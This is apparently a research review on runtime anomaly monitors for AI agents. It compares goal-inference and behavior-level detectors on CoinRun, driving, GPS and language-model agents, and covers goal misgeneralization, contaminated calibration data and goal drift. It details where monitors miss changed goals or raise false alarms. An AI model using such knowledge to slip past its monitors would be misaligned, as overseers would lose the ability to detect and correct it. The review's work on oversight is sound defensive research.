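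A monitor that raised alarms at random clearly beat the action monitors and roughly matched the Deep SVDD ones. Random alarms are spread over the whole level, so the second agent often takes over before the first has passed the coin. Without this comparison, the improvement over no help could easily look like successful detection.

To find out how much better a monitor could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two monitors directly on the test levels, which operators normally couldn't do. The monitor that received images triggered help requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's activations triggered them on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Both did far better than all the other monitors.

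Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues found that the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. If the suggestion is right, no activation monitor could have detected the misplaced coin. A backdoor is much easier to detect because the network has to respond to its trigger. The evidence that the activations don't represent the coin is indirect, though, and ledges may have been a good enough cue for the second monitor. Trying to decode the coin's position from the activations would be a more direct test.

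A larger follow-up gives no reason to expect that a better general-purpose detector would solve the problem. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policy.

### Stating the goal instead of inferring it

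Designers who know what they want can give the monitor that goal directly. With "get the coin" as the reference, each missed coin in the earlier calculation scores 3.00 nats, so five in a row score 15, compared with an average of 1.0 for five normal choices. The monitor doesn't infer anything from the calibration data, so their ambiguity doesn't affect it.

A stated goal can be hard to check from outcomes alone. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the end of each level still got it in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It got most of these coins because they were in its way. A monitor that recorded only whether the agent got the coin would flag nothing in most runs. Over ten independent runs, however, the agent would get every coin only about 0.5% of the time.

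The stated goal may also be incomplete. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The instruction "reach the yellow line" doesn't specify which of the two the designers would prefer. They would have to decide that before their monitor could flag either choice as an anomaly.

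### Predicting goals in new situations

If designers could predict which goal an agent will pursue in a new situation, they could look for conflicts with the intended goal before deployment. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far such predictions are possible. They trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents had one goal object, and others had a second one in a later stage of training.

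In the first part of the study, Brown and Young tested 108 agents, each trained in a different way. They tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, with colors and shapes that included one color and two shapes that had never been part of a goal. They ran each agent through 100 mazes per pair and recorded which object it reached first.

They then checked whether the choices were coherent, meaning that each object can be given a score so that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent prefers one object to the other. For example, if a coherent agent chooses a cross over a ring 80% of the time and a ring over a diamond 80% of the time, it must choose the cross over the diamond 94% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

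Training did not require the agents to have such consistent preferences, so their consistency is encouraging for goal inference. But the scores came from making the agent choose between the two objects in each of about 200 pairs. Ordinary calibration data from mazes with a single object would contain no such choices.

Brown and Young therefore also tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their model assigns a value to each color and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. It simulates training by raising the values of the goal object's color and shape until their sum reaches a fixed amount.

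Suppose that amount is 2, all values start at 0, and the agent learns every feature equally fast. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is already worth 1, so training on it next adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. The values are now 1.5 for red, 1 for diamond and 0.5 for cross. The red diamond is worth 2.5 and the red cross 2, so when the agent chooses between them, it picks the diamond 62% of the time. Its behavior would not reveal this preference in mazes that contain only a red cross.

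The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for training on one feature affecting another. Fitted to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, it predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7% on the same two measures. Earlier goals thus continued to influence the agents after later stages of training had begun. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 87.1% and 78.6%, so the order mattered much less.

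These percentages are for the agents used to fit the model, but its average error was only slightly larger for training histories it had not been fitted to. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than a uniform guess did.

The training history contains evidence about an agent's goals that the calibration trajectories may lack. Designers could use this history to list the goals an agent might have learned, then build test situations in which those goals conflict. Using the predictions directly as an alarm rule would be risky, because even the scores fitted to an agent's own choices were wrong in about one clear case in ten, and an alarm in any of those cases would be false.

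The study also used only simple mazes, one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed per training history. The assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features suits colored shapes, but it may fail for more complicated goals.

### Bad behavior in the calibration data

Now suppose the delivery robot sometimes cut through a staff-only area while operators were collecting calibration data. If the cell there received 20 of the 1,000 visits, it scores −ln(21/1,025) = 3.89 nats. With 100 visits, it scores 2.32. The unvisited cells on the shortest detour still score 6.93. The state monitor therefore rates the forbidden shortcut as less unusual than the sensible detour, and any threshold low enough to flag the shortcut also flags the detour.

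Contamination of this kind is probably common. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) points out that designers rarely have clean data, because they usually don't know in advance what the anomalies are. *IMPACT* (2026) ran experiments on time series with contamination rates of 2% to 10%. The more anomalies the training data contained, the worse the competing detectors performed, because they learned to accept anomalies that resembled those in the training data. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) found that most detectors, especially those based on density, also performed noticeably worse on contaminated tabular data.

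Contamination can also distort the alarm threshold. Suppose 2% of the calibration runs are bad and score higher than all the good ones. If the designers set the threshold at the 99th percentile to allow false alarms in 1% of runs, it falls in the middle of the bad runs, and the monitor misses half of them. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors trained on corrupted data but sets their thresholds on clean data, so it measures the damage to the model without the added effect of a distorted threshold.

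One remedy is to clean the data before fitting the monitor. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, train an autoencoder and track how closely its reconstruction of each data point matches the original early in training. The method removes all points that fall in sparse regions on this measure as suspected bad data, and it doesn't need to know the share of bad data in advance. But it relies on bad data being unusual, so it would do little about a robot that cut through the staff area on every trip. It might also remove the few sensible detours in the calibration data.

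A goal model helps with some of these faults because it scores behavior by how well it serves the goal, regardless of how common it is. If the robot made a pointless four-move loop on 5% of its calibration trips, a frequency model would rate the loop as fairly normal, but a model that assumes the goal is to reach the depot quickly would count four wasted moves every time, even in the calibration data.

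The staff-only shortcut is different because it serves the goal. If it saves two moves, a robot that takes it has zero regret, and one that obeys the rule appears to waste two moves. Learning the costs from the calibration data wouldn't fix this, because the robot enters the area in that data. The operators would have to state the rule themselves, and a monitor could then check whether the robot enters forbidden cells without using frequencies or goals.

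### A policy that is already random

Suppose the delivery robot has always chosen between the depots at random, with equal probability. Every sequence of ten trips then has a probability of 1/1,024 and a surprisal of 6.93 nats, so the surprisal doesn't change if the robot starts taking every parcel to A. Flagging unusually low surprisal would catch a jammed robot that normally goes to A 90% of the time, but it can't catch this one because every sequence has the same surprisal.

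A monitor that counts turns can detect the change. The probability of ten identical turns by chance, whether left or right, is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so such a run justifies an alarm. A weaker preference is harder to detect. If the robot starts going to A on 90% of its trips, all ten turns in a window will be identical only 35% of the time. A monitor that checks twenty trips and raises an alarm at seventeen or more turns in the same direction would detect this preference 87% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 0.3%.

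However, the count would miss a robot that had started to alternate strictly between the depots, since five turns each way is the most likely result. A test that counts changes of direction would detect it, because ten strictly alternating turns also have a probability of 0.002. The designers could run both tests, but they can't test for every pattern, because any sequence is unusual by some standard. A monitor that checked for a hundred separate patterns this rare would raise a false alarm in about one normal window in five.

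A frozen goal model would do no better than the likelihood score, because it would assign the depots equal value, as it did for the alternating robot. Refitting the reward with the earlier threshold of 5 nats would raise an alarm only for ten identical turns, as the count would.

A goal doesn't help describe the robot's normal behavior here, but it is useful as a guess about what the robot might start doing. The monitor can compare the probability of the recent trips under that guess with their probability under a coin toss. If the guess is a 90% preference for A, each trip to A adds ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 nats of evidence and each trip to B subtracts 1.61, so ten trips to A add 5.88 nats. If the guess is that the robot changes direction 90% of the time, the same ten trips subtract 14.5 nats.

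Designers who assume that the robot has no goal must therefore still choose what to look for, such as a shift toward one depot or a regular pattern. A monitor that measures only how improbable each sequence is will never detect any of these.

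## Experiments that run both kinds on the same trajectories

To compare the two kinds of monitor fairly, researchers have to run both on the same trajectories with the same anomalies. Few have done so. Dee and Hogg, for example, never ran a monitor of typical paths on their car park videos. Most of the data in these comparisons come from people traveling around cities rather than from trained policies.

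### One reward per person or one for a whole fleet

Oh and Iyengar represent the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. The state is the traveler's location, starting point and time since departure, and the action is the velocity. A second network, the policy, generates artificial trips, which they use to estimate the partition function Z. Each round of training raises the reward of recorded trips, lowers the reward of artificial ones, and then adjusts the policy to collect more of the new reward. Artificial trips with a high reward get extra weight if the policy rarely generates them, because the policy is still learning and would otherwise bias the estimate.

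The reward network has ten outputs, called heads, which share their earlier layers. Each head learns from its own random resample of the recorded trips, so the spread of the ten estimates shows how uncertain the reward is. The score of a step is

n(s,a) = (average reward over the ten heads − average reward in the data) / standard deviation of the reward in the data

The monitor raises an alarm when a step's score is below −2. A stricter version does so only if the heads' ten reward estimates for the step also have a standard deviation of at most 1.5. Suppose rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the heads give a new step an average reward of −0.5. The step's score is −3, so the basic version raises an alarm, but the stricter version does not if the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 2. To score a whole trip, the monitor averages the scores of its steps.

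Oh and Iyengar tested the method on two sets of GPS records. For the first, they learned a separate reward for each of ten people. They inserted other people's trips and labeled some odd detours by hand, so that one trip in ten counted as anomalous. For the second, they learned a single reward for 442 taxi drivers in Porto. The anomalies were trips of more than 50 minutes, which they cut short so that the trips could not be identified by their length. The table shows the F1 scores.

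| Monitor | Ten people | Porto taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.245 | 0.481 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.263 | 0.482 |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.274 | 0.652 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.312 | 0.678 |
| IRL | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| IRL with the uncertainty threshold | 0.495 | 0.680 |

The recurrent autoencoder, which processes the steps in order, was the best monitor without a reward, but IRL beat it for all ten people. Even IRL produced far too many false alarms for practical use. Its recall of 0.85 and precision of 0.314 imply that it flagged about 21% of normal trips, compared with about 32% for the recurrent autoencoder. When only one trip in twenty was anomalous, IRL's F1 fell to 0.264, mostly because there were fewer correct alarms for the same rate of false ones.

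IRL leads the recurrent autoencoder by 0.146 when it learns one reward per person, but by only 0.024 when it learns one reward for all the taxi drivers. The uncertainty threshold nearly eliminates IRL's lead on the taxi data because it lowers recall more than it raises precision. This fits the idea that IRL helps when the trajectories share a goal, since a person travels repeatedly to the same few places, while a taxi driver goes wherever the passenger asks.

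It doesn't establish the idea, though, because the anomalies differ as well. Another person's trip may stand out only because it passes through unfamiliar streets, and a long taxi trip isn't a change of goal if the passenger wanted to go far. A cleaner test, which Oh and Iyengar did not run, would be to learn one reward for all ten people and compare it with the ten separate rewards on the same anomalies.

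It is also unclear how much of the score reflects a goal. A flexible network given the location and time can assign a high reward to the usual street at the usual time. Oh and Iyengar suggest that high scores may indicate trips that occur more often than average. Training the network to distinguish recorded trips from artificial ones may therefore explain some of its advantage over an autoencoder, regardless of the travelers' goals. The baselines also weren't especially strong, since the local outlier factor and the support vector machine used a software library's default settings.

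One example looks promising for runtime use. On a trip with an unusual detour, the scores dropped along the detour and returned to normal on the way back. A monitor that reliably behaved like this would show operators when an anomaly starts and ends.

### The same method in simulated traffic

Oh and Iyengar's method performed very poorly in the only independent test of it described here. In *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025) compared the method with their own system, TRAP, on more than 14,000 simulated drives. A drive counted as anomalous if it broke any of several rules about zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, frequent lane changes and tailgating. The monitors were not given these labels and used laser distance measurements and detectors for lanes and road edges.

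| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.822 | 0.754 | 0.902 | 0.667 |
| Isolation forest | 0.688 | 0.949 | 0.539 | 0.592 |
| Recurrent network trained on crash labels | 0.656 | 0.925 | 0.508 | 0.552 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.611 | 0.503 | 0.777 | 0.185 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.498 | 0.724 | 0.379 | 0.313 |
| Oh and Iyengar's method | 0.411 | 0.318 | 0.579 | −0.491 |

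The isolation forest, a behavior-level monitor, splits the data at random and scores each point by how few splits isolate it. TRAP also had an AUROC of 0.90.

The reported accuracies imply that about 44% of the test drives were anomalous. A monitor that flagged every drive would therefore have an F1 of 0.611, so several of these F1 scores are less impressive than they look. The MCC is more informative. Oh and Iyengar's method had an MCC of −0.491, much worse than guessing, because it flagged 58% of the anomalous drives but about 97% of the normal ones. Reversing all its decisions would have given an MCC of +0.491, so its score contained information about the anomalies.

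A programming error is one possible explanation. Bastola and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, and a reversed sign would produce exactly this pattern. The choice of threshold also looks suspect. They report searching for the threshold with the highest F1, but flagging everything would have scored 0.611, higher than their 0.411. The search must have missed part of the range or used data with a different mix of drives.

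The method itself may also be unsuited to this task. It now had to learn a reward from 264 sensor readings instead of a location, a starting point and a time, and Z is much harder to estimate from samples in such a large space. The calibration drives also contained anomalies, so the learned reward may have favored erratic driving. And the score uses the reward of individual steps, which can be low on normal steps even when the reward explains the whole trajectory. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Bastola and colleagues report only that the method did well on sudden braking and failed on nearly everything else.

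TRAP's own success is not good evidence for goal inference. To learn its reward, Bastola and colleagues add different amounts of noise to a driving policy and rank the resulting drives from worst to best. They then train the reward to give the better drive of each pair a higher total:

P(drive j is better than drive i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards of the two drives. DistilBERT, a language model adapted to read driving data instead of words, then receives the observation, action and reward at each step and learns to predict whether the drive ends in a crash or off the road. It also trains on shortened copies of the crash drives so that it learns to recognize early signs of trouble.

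TRAP therefore learns from crash labels and a ranking of drives, and the isolation forest has neither. The recurrent network had the same crash labels and reached only 0.656, but it also differs from TRAP in its architecture and training data. A version of TRAP without the reward would show what the reward contributes, but Bastola and colleagues do not report one.

Another of their experiments suggests that clean calibration data matter at least as much. When they removed the two most common types of anomaly from the calibration drives, the isolation forest's F1 rose from 0.688 to 0.889, slightly above TRAP's 0.869. TRAP stayed ahead in three other tests with different types removed, but by no more than 0.04. So a simple monitor that uses no reward or crash labels can come close to or beat TRAP when its examples of normal driving contain fewer anomalies.

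### A trained lander

OIL-AD, from Wang and colleagues, is one of the few systems in this area tested on a trained policy. The policy learned to land the simulated moon craft by reinforcement learning and earned an average total reward of 281. The anomalies came from less capable agents, which averaged 57. OIL-AD detected these anomalies with an F1 of 0.998, compared with 0.964 for a recurrent autoencoder.

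This looks like a narrow win for goal inference, but OIL-AD is only partly a goal model. It trains a network to imitate the normal agent's actions. Just before its final step, which turns scores into probabilities, the network has one number q(s,a) for each action, and OIL-AD treats these as the long-term values of the actions. By construction,

q(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + c(s)

where c(s) is the same for every action in a state. One of OIL-AD's two measurements is the gap between the q of the action taken and the highest q available. In that gap c(s) cancels, leaving only a difference in log-probability. For the delivery robot's right turn at the junction, it is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.20. A behavior-level monitor could compute the same number.

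The other measurement does assume something like a goal. OIL-AD averages q over the actions to get a value for each state, and an extra training objective makes these values rise during normal runs. The action probabilities don't determine c(s), so training can adjust it to satisfy this objective. At runtime, the monitor measures how consistently the values rise. An agent that makes no progress should produce a flatter or more irregular curve.

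This assumption helped on the lander. Without the extra objective, F1 on the less capable agents fell from 0.998 to 0.870, below the recurrent autoencoder's score. But landing has a clear end point. If the delivery robot keeps returning to the same junction, a value that depends only on the current state can't keep rising. A network that remembers earlier steps could still produce rising values just by tracking elapsed time, without inferring anything about the robot's goal.

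The anomalies also include only losses of competence. A capable agent trained to hover or land somewhere else would be a better test of whether OIL-AD can detect a new goal. The settings for all the monitors in the comparison were chosen to maximize F1, which requires labeled anomalies.

### Waypoints and the paths between them

IHiD, a later system from the same group, contains both kinds of monitor, which Wang, Alpcan and colleagues (2025) test separately in *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection*. IHiD divides long taxi and ship journeys into waypoints, such as common turning points, and the paths between them.

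The goal-inference part uses inverse Q-learning, a form of IRL that directly learns the long-term value of choosing each next waypoint. It raises an alarm when the chosen waypoint has a low value. If the choice passes, the behavior-level part, a diffusion model, examines the path. It adds noise to the path, tries to reconstruct the original using the two waypoints as a guide, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs too much from the path taken.

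All the anomalies are artificial. A large detour can skip waypoints, while a small one stays between two of them. A route switch joins the first half of one normal journey to the second half of another. The table gives F1 scores for each part alone and for the full system.

| Data and anomaly | Inverse Q-learning | Diffusion model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis, large detours | 0.966 | 0.842 | 0.958 |
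| Taxis, small detours | 0 | 0.960 | 0.937 |
| Taxis, route switches | 0.977 | 0.559 | 0.914 |
| Ships, large detours | 0.950 | 0.662 | 0.911 |
| Ships, small detours | 0 | 0.908 | 0.891 |
| Ships, route switches | 0.893 | 0.409 | 0.831 |

The two parts receive different information, which may partly explain why the goal model detects strategic changes and the goal-free model detects clumsy paths. Inverse Q-learning receives only the waypoints, so it can't detect a small detour between them. The diffusion model takes the chosen waypoints as given, so it has little basis for detecting that the choice was strange.

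A fairer comparison would add a behavior-level monitor that counts how often travelers go from one waypoint to another. If nobody in the calibration data went from waypoint 8 to waypoint 5, this monitor would flag the move without using a reward function. It might detect route switches as well as inverse Q-learning does.

The practical case for combining inverse Q-learning with the diffusion model is stronger. The full system had an average F1 of 0.907, compared with 0.631 for inverse Q-learning alone and 0.723 for the diffusion model alone. On each type of anomaly, however, the better of the two did slightly better than the combination, probably because the combination has the false alarms of both.

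The same experiments also show that such rankings can be unstable. In the original tests of OIL-AD on taxi detours in Chengdu, it scored 0.804 against the recurrent autoencoder's 0.628. In the IHiD tests, on detours from the same city, OIL-AD scored 0.677 and the autoencoder 0.782. Differences in how the researchers prepared the routes and generated the detours were enough to reverse the order.

### The missing experiment

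None of these comparisons varies how goal-directed the agent is, and no other published test of both kinds of monitor appears to do so. Most other work on trained policies tests behavior-level monitors alone. The lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, for example, tests eight detectors, all of them behavior-level. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* also uses a behavior-level monitor, which compares each camera image with images from normal runs of a trained robot policy and raises an alarm when even the closest one is too different.

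A small version of the experiment could use delivery robots that behave identically in the calibration data, each turning left toward depot A on 90% of its trips. On some share of trips, which varies between robots, the robot chooses the turn that leads to A, with a 10% chance of a mistake. On the rest, it turns left out of habit with probability 0.9, wherever the road goes. As long as the left-hand road leads to A, a monitor given only their turns cannot tell the robots apart.

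Then the two roads swap places. The goal-inference monitor now predicts that 90% of turns will be right, while the behavior-level monitor still predicts mostly left turns. Suppose each monitor raises an alarm when four or more turns in a window of ten go against its prediction, which happens in 1.3% of normal windows before the swap. The robots have not changed, so every alarm in the table is false.

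| Share of trips guided by the goal | False alarms, goal-inference monitor | False alarms, behavior-level monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| 75% | 35% | 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 35% |
| 0% | 100% | 1.3% |

Both monitors are nearly useless after the swap when a robot acts half from habit and half toward a goal. An experiment that tested only fully goal-directed and fully habitual agents would not show this.

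The experiment also needs agents that change. Suppose the fully goal-directed robot starts to prefer depot B after the roads have swapped. It now turns left on 90% of its trips, as it did during calibration. The behavior-level monitor would raise an alarm in only 1.3% of windows, while the goal-inference monitor would raise one in nearly all of them. Researchers should therefore test every combination of a changed or unchanged agent with a changed or unchanged environment.

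With trained networks, the researchers could vary the share of training runs in which the roads swap. A network trained without swaps can succeed by always turning left, but one trained with frequent swaps has to learn to find A. The effect of adding swaps may not be gradual, since moving the coin in only 2% of training levels substantially changed the CoinRun agent's behavior. The researchers would therefore have to measure how each network responds to the swap instead of assuming that more varied training makes it proportionally more goal-directed. They could also train policies that switch goals, discount hyperbolically or imitate several drivers, each of which would make the goal inference fail in a different way.

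Experimenters should not select the policies by the goal-directedness measure MEG alone, because that would favor a monitor built on the same maximum-entropy model. They could avoid this by setting the training conditions first and then computing MEG as a check.

Knowing the true reward also helps. *IR³* (2026) tests a form of IRL on language models against five known reward models, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. The missing experiment needs similar repetition, because a hundred runs of one network are weak evidence of what another training run would produce.

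The two monitors should have the same inputs, memory of earlier steps and calibration trajectories. Both should output action probabilities, so that they differ only in whether they derive these from a reward function or directly from past behavior. Researchers should set both thresholds for the same false alarm rate, using only held-out normal runs. They could then compare recall, detection delay and false alarms after the environment changes.

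Some anomalies are easier to detect than others. Because the researchers would know the exact policy before and after each change, they could compute the ratio of every trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. No monitor with the same data can beat an alarm based on this ratio, so comparing a monitor with that alarm would show how much of any failure comes from the monitor and how much from a lack of evidence.

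If the goal-inference monitor's advantage comes from the reward function, it should be largest for goal-directed policies in changed environments and disappear as policies become more habitual. If a behavior-level monitor calibrated on several road layouts did as well as the goal-inference monitor at every level of habit, the benefit would come from varied data rather than from inferring a goal.

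## Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text describing its situation, often writes out its reasoning, and issues an action, such as a command to a computer. The program adds the result to the text and repeats the cycle, sometimes for days. The agent's state is all the text so far, so almost no state occurs twice. A monitor therefore can't count the agent's past choices in the same state, as it could for the delivery robot at its junction. It has to work with summaries, such as which kinds of command occur in a run, or use a second language model to read the transcript.

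It is also unclear how far these agents pursue goals at all. They first learn to imitate text by many writers, and developers then train them to complete tasks.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether language models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

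error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose depot A is the correct destination and the delivery robot goes there on 90% of its trips. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.1), and the correct answer is (1, 0). Using squared distances,

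bias² = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02

A trip to A lies 0.02 from the average and a trip to B lies 1.62 from it, so

variance = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18

The error-incoherence is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but squared distances gave similar results.

The experiments, run in the summer of 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its training objective. For software repairs, the answer was the list of tests that the repaired program passed. The experiments usually collected at least 30 answers per question, each with a new random seed. For GPQA and MMLU,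 the worked examples in the prompt also varied.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer and, in software repair, on tasks where they took more actions. Among the Qwen3 models on GPQA, incoherence rose with reasoning length by nearly the same amount at every model size, although the larger models made fewer mistakes.

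Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this pattern. But when the answers to each question were split into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was substantially more incoherent and about equally accurate. A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A run that is unusually long for its task may therefore be a useful sign that its outcome is hard to predict, though not that it is more likely to be wrong.

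Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Bias and variance both shrank as the models grew, but on hard questions variance shrank more slowly than bias.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned where the lowest point was before they could reach it reliably. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, people, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is evidence about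 people's impressions more than about how the systems behave.

In an online summary, Hägele and colleagues call the result on long tasks their most robust finding and describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, but they still worry about goals that developers train for by mistake.

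### Inconsistent errors do not rule out a goal

RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, has little to do with whether the model pursues a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, even though it would nearly always do what it aimed to do. The measure would also rate a broken model that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent.

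The delivery robot supports this objection. The table compares three versions of it, with A as the correct depot.

| Robot | Trips to A | Error-incoherence | Goal-directedness (MEG) for "reach A", nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prefers B | 10% | 0.1 | 0.37 |

The robot that reliably pursues A has the highest incoherence, because its few mistakes are exceptions to its usual behavior. The robot with no goal is in the middle. With two options and one repeated question, error-incoherence equals the share of correct answers.

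RobertM also argues that the evidence leans toward larger models being less incoherent. For the Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The small networks in the optimizer experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal.

One of the paper's authors accepted some of this in a reply and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author distinguished this from the consistency of errors within a single transcript, which the study didn't measure. For a runtime monitor, consistency within a run matters at least as much. If an agent picks one of two targets at random when it starts and then pursues it for hours, its errors are inconsistent across runs, but it has a clear goal in the run the monitor is watching.

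*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The correlation between longer reasoning and lower coherence might then reflect the questions instead of the models. This weakens any claim that long reasoning makes a model less coherent, but a monitor can still use the correlation without knowing its cause.

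### Asking the agent again

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging nine answers from the robot that prefers A would cut its variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. They consider averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, because an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

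A monitor can still sample several proposed actions before letting the agent carry one out. Suppose the agent has two options and proposes the harmful one 10% of the time. After the first proposal, the monitor draws five more and raises an alarm if at least three differ from the first. This check would catch 99% of the harmful actions and flag about 1% of the good ones. But if the agent proposes the harmful action 90% of the time, the same check catches fewer than 1% of the harmful actions and flags nearly all the good ones.

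This check compares the agent's action with its usual choice, so it catches occasional slips but misses consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The new proposals also all start from the same transcript, so an earlier mistake in it could distort all of them.

### Losing track of the instructions

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal as a run gets longer. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A model that OpenAI trained specifically to remember instructions stayed within them for longer. OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

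*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that such forgetting explains most of the incoherence in long runs. The essay distinguishes forgetting from failing to look for important information and from having the wrong values, and proposes tests to tell the three apart. If repeating the relevant instruction just before a decision corrects the agent's behavior, the agent had forgotten it. If giving the agent a way to ask for more information helps, it had failed to look for that information. Wrong values would explain the remaining failures. Nobody has reported running these tests on the Hot Mess data, so the prediction is still a guess.

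Suppose an agent normally violates a formatting instruction on 1% of its steps, but late in a long run the rate rises to 5%. An alarm at four or more violations in 100 steps would catch this 74% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of normal windows. The count alone doesn't show whether the agent forgot the instruction or now gives it less weight. After an alarm, a monitor could test this by repeating the instruction. If the rate then returns to 1%, forgetting is the better explanation, and operators have no reason to infer a new goal.

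### Inferring a reward from a model's replies

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, apply IRL to language models trained to avoid toxic language. They pair each reply from a trained model with one from the original model and assume that the trained model's reply has the higher reward. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that a frozen language model uses to represent the reply. The maximum-entropy version computes the probability of a preference as TRAP does, but first divides the difference between the two rewards, Δ, by τ, a number that sets how strongly the difference affects the probability.

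Many sets of weights fit the same pairs. To narrow them down, Patel and colleagues give extra attention to failures, the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They train a second set of weights only on these pairs, with a lower τ. If Δ is 0.2, halving τ from 1 to 0.5 makes training push the two rewards apart 1.8 times as strongly.

They prove that requiring a clear gap on failures leaves a smaller set of possible rewards. But most added requirements would do the same, and a smaller set may not contain the correct reward. If two replies are about equally good, requiring a gap between them would exclude the correct reward. Their experiments are more persuasive. They report that their rewards matched the known training reward better than those from standard IRL did. Retraining a model on these rewards reduced toxicity almost as much as using the original reward.

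These are single replies, with one known objective. The method ignores how a reply affects later situations, so it can't be used to infer the goal of a long series of commands. Patel and colleagues also compare two versions of a model, while a runtime monitor usually has just one.

### A language model in a maze

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests IRL on an agent that takes many steps. The language model gpt-oss-20b has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square in a small grid. At every step it receives a complete text map, writes some reasoning and chooses one of four directions. The researchers fitted a maximum-entropy model in which the value of an action depends on the square it leads to. Its features are the language model's activations for each state.

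The inferred values predicted 29.2% of withheld actions when the language model had to answer without reasoning, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.2% when it could reason first. The same method did substantially better on actions from a planning program that always moves optimally, so part of the difficulty is probably that the language model doesn't always move optimally.

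The agent still seems to have had a goal. In a separate analysis of its reasoning, the direction it favored at each point was among the best available 76.7% of the time. A monitor that knew the goal and the map would probably have predicted the agent's moves much better than one that relied on the inferred values.

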